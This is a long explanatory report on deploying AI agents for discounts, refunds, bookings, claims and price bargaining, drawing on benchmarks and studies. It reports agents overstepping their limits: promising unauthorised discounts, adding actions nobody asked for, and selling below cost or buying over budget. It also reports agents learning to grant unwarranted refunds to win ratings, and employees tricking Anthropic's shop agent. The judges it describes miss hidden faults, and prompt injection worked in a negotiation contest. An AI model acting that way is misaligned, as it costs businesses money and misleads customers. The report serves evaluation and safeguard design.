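T-Tech automates only low-risk actions and switches automation off for a type of request when quality drops. The study doesn't cover discounts, and the method would suit them badly. If a shopper asked for 30% off the €400 coat, the critic would estimate whether an operator would have agreed, not whether the shop should. If operators had tended to give in to persistent shoppers, the model would learn to do the same, and the critic would approve those discounts.

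Logs are the last layer. AWS's gateway records each decision, so the shop can see that the agent tried to apply 30% and that a rule blocked it. A log doesn't prevent anything at the time, but it would let the shop discover the three 10% discounts and fix the tool. A log of tool calls wouldn't show a discount that the agent promised but never tried to apply.

### Why blocking the discount doesn't block the promise

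A model can promise a discount even when the shop has removed the discount tool and every other route to a lower price. If a shopper asks for 30% off, the model might reply, "Good news, you have 30% off!", and the chat software delivers this like any other message. Because the model has made no tool call, the gateway and the ceiling aren't applied and the supervisor receives no request. The shopper still sees €400 at the checkout. The shop hasn't lost any money yet, but the shopper has a written promise from its website.

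This happened to a British shop whose chatbot offered a customer 80% off. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* warns that in Australia a chatbot that over-promises on refunds or discounts can expose the retailer to a claim of misleading conduct. Of the layers above, only the prompt and a critic that also checks messages affect what the model writes, so the shop needs separate controls on what the chatbot tells customers.

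A company could have the software send only approved wording whenever the conversation turns to price. An employee would write the sentences in advance, such as "I can't change prices in this chat, but here are our current offers." The model might choose among them but could not write its own. This is very reliable, but for questions about money it brings back the scripted chatbot that companies were trying to replace. A shopper who asks whether she can combine a gift card with the winter sale may get an answer to a different question. The software also has to recognise that a message is about price.

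Another remedy is to check each message before it goes out. A simple filter could block any reply that contains a percentage or the word "discount". It would catch "you have 30% off" but miss "I'll knock a third off for you", and it would also block a reply saying that a coat is 30% wool.

More elaborate checks compare the meaning of a message with the company's rules. AWS sells one called Automated Reasoning checks. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes its two steps. The software first translates the message into values, so "you have 30% off" might become "discount = 30". It then applies the rules to those values, and a rule limiting discounts to 10% would make this message invalid. The second step is exact, but the first depends on interpretation. For example, "I'm sure we can do something about the price" might be an offer or just politeness.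 The software has a separate result for ambiguous translations.

AWS's two accuracy claims differ because the first is about the logic step and the second is about the whole product. An AWS director told PYMNTS that automated reasoning gives "a 100% verifiable truth" (PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI’s Hallucinations*), while AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gives the lower figure in its title. Both claims come from the vendor, and "up to" describes the best case. Even at 99%, a shop that sends 10,000 messages a day would get about 100 wrong verdicts. Some would let a bad promise through and others would block a harmless sentence. The check also has to wait for the complete message, so the shopper can't watch the reply appear word by word.

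The shop could also treat an offer as valid only if the pricing system issued it. The pricing system would give each offer a reference number, a price and an expiry date, and the chat window would show it in a box that the model can't write in. The checkout would accept only these offers. Honest shoppers could then tell a real offer from something the model wrote in the chat. Taking ordinary prices straight from the shop's records would also prevent errors like those of Woolworths' shopping assistant in Australia, which Inside Retail reports gave unclear or incorrect answers about product prices in tests.

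The shop has to connect the chat to its pricing system and keep the two consistent. It also has to tell shoppers about the rule, and many won't read the notice. A shopper who has just read "you have 30% off" will be annoyed to learn that the sentence didn't count, and a court may not treat the notice as decisive. The shop would probably do best to combine the remedies by letting the agent talk freely about sizes and delivery, giving it approved wording for refusals, and having all offers come from the pricing system.

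### Journey Beyond's narrow agents

Journey Beyond, an Australian tour operator that runs The Ghan and other long-distance trains, was worried mainly about what its software might say. iTnews' *Journey Beyond finds safer path to customer AI with agentic agents* (2026) reports that its technology chief, Madhumita Mazumdar, had tested a chatbot for the company's safari resort. She asked whether she would see a tiger, and the chatbot correctly said no. When she asked whether she would see one "if a zebra is equal to a tiger", it said yes. That answer is almost defensible because the question was hypothetical, but a shopper could use the same trick on a price by asking what she would pay if a regular customer were equal to an employee.

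Journey Beyond chose agents built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform, which it could restrict to defined tasks and approved sources. Mazumdar repeated her question with the same data, and the new agent told her that a zebra is not a tiger. One question that she already knew to ask is weak evidence that the platform resists such tricks in general. SharkNinja, a maker of household appliances, has a better test. Its call-centre staff spend a few minutes every day trying to trip up its agent, and a manager there told Salesforce that they found more unusual cases in two weeks than scripted tests had found in two months.

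As iTnews describes it, the agent for Journey Beyond's rail trips answers questions about matters such as wheelchair access and diets, and can look up a customer's booking after checking her identity. It doesn't make bookings, but gives customers a booking link when they are ready to buy. If it can't answer a question, it opens a case so that an employee can reply later. Keeping the agent from making bookings limits the damage from a wrong tool call, but a wrong answer about a costly trip lasting several days could still mislead someone into buying it.

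Mazumdar said that the company's four agents had handled more than 15,000 conversations in a year and that over 80% of enquiries needed no follow-up. Contact-centre staff monitor the answers for accuracy. The agents can't yet recognise when to hand over to a person, so a customer who wants one has to ask. Mazumdar said this was harder to fix than it seems, because the AI "sounds quite confident" even when it lacks enough information.

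## How far bookings, claims and refunds are automated

Journey Beyond's rail agent gives the customer a booking link and stops just before the sale. Other agents complete bookings, file claims and pay some refunds, but they usually have to pass the case to a person at some point. This handoff comes late in a booking and around the middle of a claim. For a refund, it depends on whether the company owes the money.

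### Bookings, from identity check to reversal

The public test tau-bench (τ-bench) shows what a booking agent needs to be able to do. Sierra released it in June 2024 with simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop, and has since added a telecoms company and a bank. *CAST* (2026) counts six tools that let the airline agent change records. The agent can book or cancel a trip, change the flights, passengers or baggage, or send a travel certificate, according to the tool list in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). The list also has a tool for transferring the customer to a person, but none for changing a fare.

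The agent first has to identify the customer. This is easy in a text chat if she has logged in or can paste her booking reference, but much harder by telephone. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* tested voice agents on simulated callers with accents, background noise and poor connections. Identity checks were the main bottleneck, because an agent that misheard a name or an email address could not usefully continue. The voice agents completed 26 to 38% of tasks in these conditions and 31 to 51% with clean audio. Text models that reason before they answer completed about 85%.

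In the flight change described earlier, the reservation system recalculated the fee, so a model that misread the fare rules could have quoted a wrong price but couldn't have charged it.

Rules don't always determine which payment card an agent should charge. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, describes tasks in which the customer has several cards and her instructions don't specify which to use. The agent has to pick one, so whether it passes depends on luck. An agent serving real customers should ask, or show the customer a form where she can choose.

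The agent then needs a clear yes from the customer. Sierra found that background noise can drown out a caller's "yes", so the agent keeps asking. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) also reports that many models carry out the right actions and then add "helpful" extras without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card. An airline can guard against such extras by having its software ask for confirmation before each change.

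An agent can also reverse a booking if the fare allows it. But if a passenger misreads the agent's message and buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, she isn't entitled to a refund under the fare rules, and somebody has to decide whether to make an exception. (If the agent caused the mistake, the airline may also be liable.) An agent can therefore handle all five steps as long as the case fits the rules, and a person takes over when the customer wants an exception.

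### How reliable agents are in simulated tasks

In the tau-bench test, a language model plays the customer. To pass, the agent must leave the reservations database in exactly the right state and tell the customer every fact the task requires (*AppSci-Bench*, 2026). The version used in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) has 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks. The shop tasks include returns, exchanges and cancellations.

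When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best of 12 models but succeeded less than half the time (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Scores are now much higher, but Yano and colleagues found two faults in the test that make the scores hard to interpret. About 10% of the airline and shop tasks were impossible or had an answer that depended on chance. The scoring software also left out runs that kept ending in an empty response or a garbled tool call, even when the model caused the failure. The table gives Yano and colleagues' results for the English airline tasks.

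| Model | Original scoring | Corrected scoring | Corrected scoring, 41 tasks that needed no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3% | 28.7% | 30.1% |

Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended half its airline runs with an empty response and still got the highest score in the first column. The large models' scores barely changed when the scoring method changed, but rose by seven or eight points once the faulty tasks were gone. On the 80 shop tasks that needed no repair, the best score was lower, at 90%. On repaired tasks in Japanese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of airline tasks and 84.5% of shop tasks.

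Older results are even more doubtful. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for AI agents, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys.

The simulated customers make mistakes too. Yano and colleagues used a language model to identify why GLM-5.2 failed in 63 of its 342 runs on the Japanese shop tasks. The model attributed 36 failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test itself. If that is right, the agent was at fault in about 7% of all runs. Real customers may be harder or easier to deal with than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two on 165 of these tasks.

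Because a single success rate doesn't show whether an agent would handle the same request correctly every time, Sierra uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An airline's AI agent that gets a certain kind of flight change right 90% of the time would therefore be more likely than not to make at least one mistake with eight such passengers, though each passenger would still have a 90% chance of getting the right flight.

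Testers run each task several times and estimate pass^k from the results. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For example, an agent that succeeds in three of four runs has a pass^1 of 75%. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%, and pass^4 is zero because one run failed. Testers then average each figure over all the tasks.

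This average can differ greatly from the 43% in the first calculation because some tasks are harder than others. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%.

Sierra's banking tasks show the same effect. They are harder because the agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents and make nearly ten tool calls per task on average. At launch in March 2026, the best model had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been only 0.4%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%, where equal difficulty would have given a pass^4 of 2%. The failures clearly cluster in certain tasks, so a company that can identify the types of request its agent regularly gets wrong can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest.

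The banking scores have kept rising. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same tasks, Qwen3.8 Max led in late 2026 with 51.3%. The best models still fail about half of these tasks, compared with perhaps one in 20 valid airline tasks. Finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. At launch, models reached only about 40% even when Sierra gave them exactly the documents they needed.

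Agents with similar success rates can also differ in consistency. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers only the airline tasks without known faults. Its top agent succeeded 83.1% of the time and scored 0.77 for getting the same outcome in repeated runs. Another succeeded 78.5% of the time but scored only 0.50. The second agent would be harder to supervise, because it might fail at a request it had previously handled correctly.

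### Claims and the difference between paying and refusing

An insurance claim starts much like a booking. The agent identifies the customer, asks what happened, collects photographs and receipts, requests any that are missing, and files the claim. Deciding the claim is harder because it depends on facts that aren't in the insurer's records. Somebody has to judge whether the damage happened as the customer described, whether the policy covers it and what the repair should cost. These things are usually easier to judge from a vet's invoice than from a photograph of a dented car door.

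Pet insurance therefore looks fairly easy to automate, and customers claim often enough to make it worthwhile. Lemonade, an American insurer, reports that its cost per pet insurance claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, and partly credits AI. This is presumably the cost of handling a claim, since $14 is too little to cover most vet's bills. The figure doesn't show how many claims software paid without human involvement, because better tools for claims staff or a larger share of simple claims would also have reduced it.

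An AI agent can make the right decision but record it incorrectly. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a test that includes 101 support tasks in car insurance. An agent fails if it enters the right decision in a nonstandard form. The form can matter because another program may read the entry to make the payment.

Insurers have good reasons to automate approvals before denials. Software can immediately approve a small claim with a matching invoice, and a wrong approval costs at most the sum paid. A wrong denial can lead to an appeal, a complaint to the regulator or a lawsuit. It therefore makes sense to let software pay the clear claims and send the rest to a person, who decides whether to pay. This is an inference from insurers' incentives, and counts of automatic approvals and denials would be better evidence.

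European law also limits full automation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records, so they affect injury claims more than luggage claims.

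The article doesn't distinguish between approvals and denials, but a customer whose insurer has paid in full has little reason to contest the decision, so in practice it mostly affects denials and partial payments. It also leaves room for dispute about which decisions are significant. Refusing €30,000 for a destroyed kitchen surely qualifies, but refusing €30 for a broken umbrella probably doesn't. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the person involved must have real influence on the decision, so an employee who confirms every denial without looking at it wouldn't be enough.

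Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has forbidden health insurers to use software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified health professional must make those decisions, but the ban doesn't mention approving care.

### Refunds the company owes

A refund under a written policy can be almost as easy to check as a booking. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a shop's support desk with a procedure of eight rules. Suppose a customer wants to return €120 boots, and the shop charges a 10% restocking fee. The agent must verify who she is, look up the order, read the refund policy for those boots and confirm that she is eligible before it issues a refund, which must be exactly the authorised amount, €108. If she isn't eligible, it must escalate the case. It may use only details from the request or an earlier lookup, and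 its final reply may claim only what it has seen.

The agent in this procedure either pays the refund or escalates the request, and never makes the final decision to refuse, much like the insurer's software that pays only clear claims. Four of the six scenarios end with escalation, because the return period has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else or the shop has already refunded it.

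Mohammadi tested how well another language model could check the agent's work. He put one fault into each of 300 copies of correct runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, and added 100 correct runs. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The payment tool, like many real ones, would pay without an eligibility check, so the agent could skip the check, issue the refund and send the same reply.

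Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply exactly as it was. The agent might have skipped the eligibility check, refunded the wrong amount, looked up an invented product or fetched the order again when it should have read the policy. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, which looks like partial success. But it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so it detected nothing. It also raised false alarms on 33 of the 100 correct runs. In 75 of the faulty runs the agent had refunded too much while the reply still gave the right sum. The boot customer would have read "€108" and received €120. (Real agents may slip up less neatly. When a model ran the desk, its replies always gave the amount it had actually refunded.)

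The same model did far better when Mohammadi showed it every step and told it to check each one. It caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 100 correct runs, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a shop's refunds were faulty, about 40% of the alarms would be false.

Even this judge rarely detected invented promises in the reply, such as a cancelled subscription or a courier who would collect the item tomorrow. It caught a false promise of a €10 voucher all 8 times, but it caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. Mohammadi also tested ordinary code with a separate list of checks, such as whether an eligibility check came before the refund and whether the amount was right. The code caught every skipped eligibility check and wrong amount, but it missed every invented promise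 because it didn't check the reply's wording.

These results come from one simulated shop, and the judge was a small model, much weaker than those now on sale. A stronger model might catch the promises, but no model can detect a missing eligibility check from a reply that would be the same with or without it.

Tau-bench has a similar limitation. It compares the final records, so it would detect the extra €12 but not a skipped eligibility check if the refund turned out to be due. In *AppSci-Bench*, a judge also scores compliance with policy, but that score doesn't count towards the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore audits separately what the agent did and what it told the customer about the policy.

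### Refunds that policy only permits

A company's policy may also permit refunds that the company doesn't owe. An agent that learns from experience could start to grant these too freely. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they gave agents a memory of earlier conversations and the ratings that followed. In one simulation, an agent served customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From this it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

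The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a ready-made memory. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5, chose the action that had earned good ratings in the past over the one that served the customer or the company. Without the memory, none of the models did so. Telling them to treat the memories as reference material reduced the average rate of such choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

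The 60% covers cases from four fields, with memories the researchers designed to be tempting, so it doesn't measure how often agents issue wrongful refunds. The evidence for the sudden change at round 60 also comes from only one model, tested on ten requests at a time. But the mechanism is plausible, and human staff who depend on customer ratings face the same temptation. An eligibility check in code would stop the agent from issuing a refund that policy doesn't allow, whatever its memory contained. A goodwill payment has no such rule to check, so the company can only cap its size.

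The ceilings in AWS's examples, from $100 to $1,000, illustrate its software and are not limits that a retailer has announced. Retailers have a good reason to keep their real ceilings secret. A customer who knows that the agent can pay up to $100 without a supervisor's approval is likely to ask for about $100.

The law can require companies to pay refunds they once gave as goodwill. California's Assembly Bill 578, in force since 1 January 2026, requires food-delivery platforms to refund orders that never arrive or arrive wrong. Morehouse (2026), who works for the vendor Gryphon AI, writes in *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* that the refund must include taxes, fees and tips and go back to the original form of payment. A platform may refuse only if it can show that the customer was responsible or if it has evidence of fraud. Restaurant Dive describes repayment to the original form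 of payment as an option the platform must offer. On either account, customers who want their money back don't have to accept app credit.

AB 578 still lets platforms use automated systems for complaints, but they must let the customer reach a person promptly when automation can't solve the problem. The law makes refunds easier to automate by fixing the amount and the grounds for refusal. A platform may still be unable to verify a claim, because its records may show that the courier reached the door but not whether every item was in the bag. If the customer reports a missing item, the agent can pay the refund or look for signs of fraud, such as repeated identical complaints. Because platforms need evidence only to refuse a refund, the law gives them another reason to automate approvals first.

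Refunds can therefore be either rule-determined actions or concessions. A €20 refund for a missing curry and a €20 goodwill payment to the hotel guest woken by drilling might go through the same tool, but only the first has a correct amount that somebody could check afterwards. The hotel could automate the second with a rule that an agent could easily apply, such as €20 for any guest who reports building noise before eight. But the hotel could then no longer give more to a guest who had a miserable night and nothing to one who slept through it, and anyone who heard about the rule could ask for €20.

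## Why bargaining is harder to delegate than booking

Suppose a dealer lists a used motorcycle at $1,000. The dealer would rather keep it than sell for less than $800, and a customer in the dealer's web chat would pay up to $950. The $800 and $950 are their reservation prices, and neither side knows the other's. Any price between them leaves both better off than no sale. Economists call the $150 difference the surplus, and bargaining determines how the two sides split it. At $870, the dealer gets $70 and the customer gets $80.

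### Why nobody can mark the answer

Anyone with the fare rules could check that the passenger in the earlier example owed €40 plus the difference in price for her flight change. But if an agent sells the motorcycle for $870, the dealer can't tell from the list price, the lowest acceptable price and the price paid whether the agent bargained well. That depends on the most the customer would have paid, which she has no reason to reveal, even afterwards. The agent did very well if her limit was $875, but gave up $80 if it was $950.

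Only a price below $800 is clearly wrong, and a simple software check can block that sale. An agent that refuses to go below $960 loses the sale and the whole $150, but this mistake is harder to spot because the agent's log contains no improper discounts or broken rules.

As with the hotel's goodwill payments, the dealer could compare the agent's average results with those of salespeople. But that wouldn't show which conversations had gone wrong, so the developers would have little idea what to fix.

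Bargaining also requires the agent to keep a secret. An airline can publish its change fees without losing money, but a customer who learns that the dealer would accept $800 can offer exactly that, refuse to pay more and take the whole $150. MIT Sloan Executive Education's *AI Meets Negotiation* reports that negotiation professor Jared Curhan learned at a conference on the subject that people can trick some bots into revealing their final offers early.

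The dealer could keep the $800 minimum out of the model's text, so that the model can't reveal it, and let separate software accept or refuse each offer. But if that software accepts everything from $800 up, a patient customer can find the minimum by offering $700, then $710, and so on until the software accepts $800. To prevent this, the agent must sometimes refuse a profitable offer in the hope of a better one. A written policy can't easily specify when to refuse, because that depends on how the particular customer is likely to respond.

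### Repeated tries

A customer who wants an improper discount can keep starting new conversations until one succeeds, even if the agent refuses the first nine times. Repeated attempts are of no use to a passenger changing a flight, who wants the change to be right the first time.

Suppose an agent grants an improper discount in one conversation out of ten. If the conversations are independent, a customer who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one improper discount (1 − 0.9^10). Reducing the error rate to 1% lowers that chance to just under 10%, but a customer who tries a hundred times would still have a 63% chance.

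Letting customers bargain repeatedly costs the dealer money even if the agent never goes below $800. Suppose the agent's final prices are spread evenly between $800 and $950. A customer who bargains once pays $875 on average, while one who bargains ten times and takes the lowest offer pays about $814.

Real attempts to bargain aren't independent, because a customer learns which arguments work and is more likely to succeed on later tries. A human salesperson recognises returning customers and can stick to the price he quoted them before, but an agent in an anonymous chat can't recognise them. The dealer can require a login and have the agent stick to its last quote, but that doesn't help much if ten friends share a script.

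### Agents that ignore their own limits

Most experiments on bargaining by language models have the models bargain with each other, which lets researchers run thousands of negotiations cheaply. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 to its reasoning model o3, on a sample of 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller received the wholesale cost, as estimated by GPT-4o, and the buyer received one of five budgets. The lowest budget was 20% below wholesale cost, so any deal at that level had to put the buyer over budget, the seller below cost, or both.

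Both agents had instructions to reject deals outside their limits, but some buyer agents still went over budget or offered more than the retail price, and some seller agents sold below cost. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a customer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The customer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900.

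Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how often such failures happen in a wholesale deal. A seller whose goods cost $30 per unit to produce negotiates the quantity and total payment with a retailer, who will sell them at $60 each. The retailer expects to sell either about 80 units or about 40, and only the retailer knows which. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations, including a main block of 2,160 in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself.

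| Level | Models | Share of possible surplus achieved | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The 19.2% comes mostly from two older models that don't reason before they answer. One side took a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason.

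Liang and Xu wanted to measure how well the models bargain, so they left out the safeguards that companies put around such systems, such as cost checks, approval rules and human sign-off, which would have hidden some of the mistakes. The 19.2% therefore isn't an estimate of what a company with an authority limit in code would lose. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals whose causes they broke down, the buyer lost money because it had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. In the other 29, the seller had sold below cost, which a price floor in code would have prevented.

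### Agents that give too much away within their limits

How the surplus is divided is harder for a company to control, because a price floor in software doesn't affect the split. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer ended up with 91% of the surplus. With GPT-5.2 on both sides, the buyer got 38%. If the same shares applied to the motorcycle, it would sell for about $813 in the first case and $893 in the second, and both prices would pass the dealer's check.

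Liang and Xu also had the three flagship models bargain with each other, since an agent's customers would not be copies of it. Gemini-3-Pro did best, keeping 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Whether the buyer had high or low demand made little difference to the split, although low-demand buyers agreed to loss-making deals somewhat more often (6.3% against 3.9%).

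Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A company that picks a weak model to sell its goods may therefore lose more than a customer who picks a weak model to buy them. GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models closed many deals at low margins, while GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit per sale but closed few.

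Buyers with a large budget gave in more readily than buyers with a small one, even though Zhu and colleagues had told all of them to get the lowest possible price. Some of that difference is automatic, because a buyer with little money can only agree to low prices. But if the rest arose because buyers with more money tried less hard, an authority limit could have a similar effect on a seller's agent. An agent that knows it may go down to $800 might give in sooner than one that believes its limit is $850. The experiment didn't vary the seller's floor, so this is only a guess.

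*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models bargain. The researchers paid 216 Americans to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour, so a player who valued blue chips at 90 cents could gain by buying them from one who valued them at 20 cents. Players took turns proposing trades, with three turns each. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program, which estimated the other players' values from the trades they accepted and refused.

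The statistical program did best, achieving up to 80% of the greatest possible gain across the versions of the game. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% and the language models up to 62%, but they reached these similar totals in different ways. People proposed trades that looked fair, and the other players often refused them. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave the other side a good deal, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted.

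That generosity cost the models little as a group, because every group contained only one kind of player, so the money stayed within it. A dealer's agent that made similar offers to a human customer would give away the dealer's money, and the customer might not be as generous in return. Qian and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person could have taken from GPT-4o. Both models also date from 2024. The researchers tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

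### How much the instructions matter

In Liang and Xu's experiment, each agent's prompt included a number for its patience, the share of a deal's value that remained after each round of delay. An agent set to 0.9 lost 10% per round and one set to 0.4 lost 60%. Both sides knew both numbers. The buyer got 40% of the surplus when the seller was more patient and 71% when the buyer was. Game theory predicts about 13% and 91%, so the agents seem to drift towards an even split whatever their bargaining position.

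Liang and Xu describe patience as the strongest driver of the split, accounting for 90% of the variation their analysis explains, but the analysis explains only about 15% of the variation between deals. The rest comes from chance and from factors it left out, such as differences between providers. A company can therefore shift its average price with a better prompt and still have little idea what the next customer will pay.

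Prompts were the whole point of a competition that Curhan helped to run. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked participants to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in skill had to come from the instructions. Each agent then met every other in three tasks, the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. An early draft covers about 120,000 negotiations with 253 participants. MIT Sloan puts the published total at more than 180,000. (Liang and Xu give it as 182,812, with 286 participants.)

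Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often and left their opponents more satisfied, but they got less from the deals they made than cold agents did, while dominant agents got more. This is awkward for a company that wants one agent for everything, because customer-service agents are supposed to be warm. The manner that calms a passenger with a lost suitcase could cost a dealer money when negotiating price. A dealer might still prefer a warm agent if the extra sales make up for the lower prices.

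These figures come from agents negotiating with other agents. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, and the people's ratings of the experience correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (0.54). This suggests that people like warm agents too, but it doesn't show whether they pay them more or less.

Prompt injection also worked in the competition, and Vaccaro and colleagues count it among the tactics that conventional negotiation theory doesn't fully explain.

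### Anthropic's shop

In these experiments the other side mostly wanted a good deal. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, many of the customers were trying to fool the agent. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the first month or so, when Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers in the company's internal chat.

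Employees talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it then let many other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes at a loss. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

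Claudius also passed up an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. Much as in Liang and Xu's experiment, no software enforced a minimum price, so the losses show how the model behaved without one.

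In the December instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran the shop on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and could now always see what it had paid for each item. It had instructions to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent, Seymour Cash, was its manager and was supposed to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

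Seymour Cash probably contributed little to the improvement. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity had moved from discounts, which cost the shop part of a sale, to concessions that cost it the entire sale. Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses, so it was a poor substitute for human approval.

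It's hard to tell which change helped most, because Anthropic altered the models, the tools and the instructions. The customers' behavior changed too. Anthropic says that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for his choice of name for the manager. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also found ways to get things for free when Anthropic handed the shop over to them.

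Anthropic concluded that Claudius had become much better at honest business but was still easy for people to mislead if they tried. The evidence comes from one small shop, whose customers knew they were in an experiment and had been more or less invited to misbehave. A car dealer's customers would be less playful but would have much more money at stake.

### Anthropic's marketplace

Anthropic's next experiment used AI agents for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted offers and haggled, and nobody could step in. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version whose results counted, and the employees then handed over the goods.

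Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it secretly gave each person an even chance of having either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The price differences may be slightly too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

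People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 those of the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company would have the same difficulty judging its agent from a single sale. It could compare thousands of sales, but only if it had tried more than one agent.

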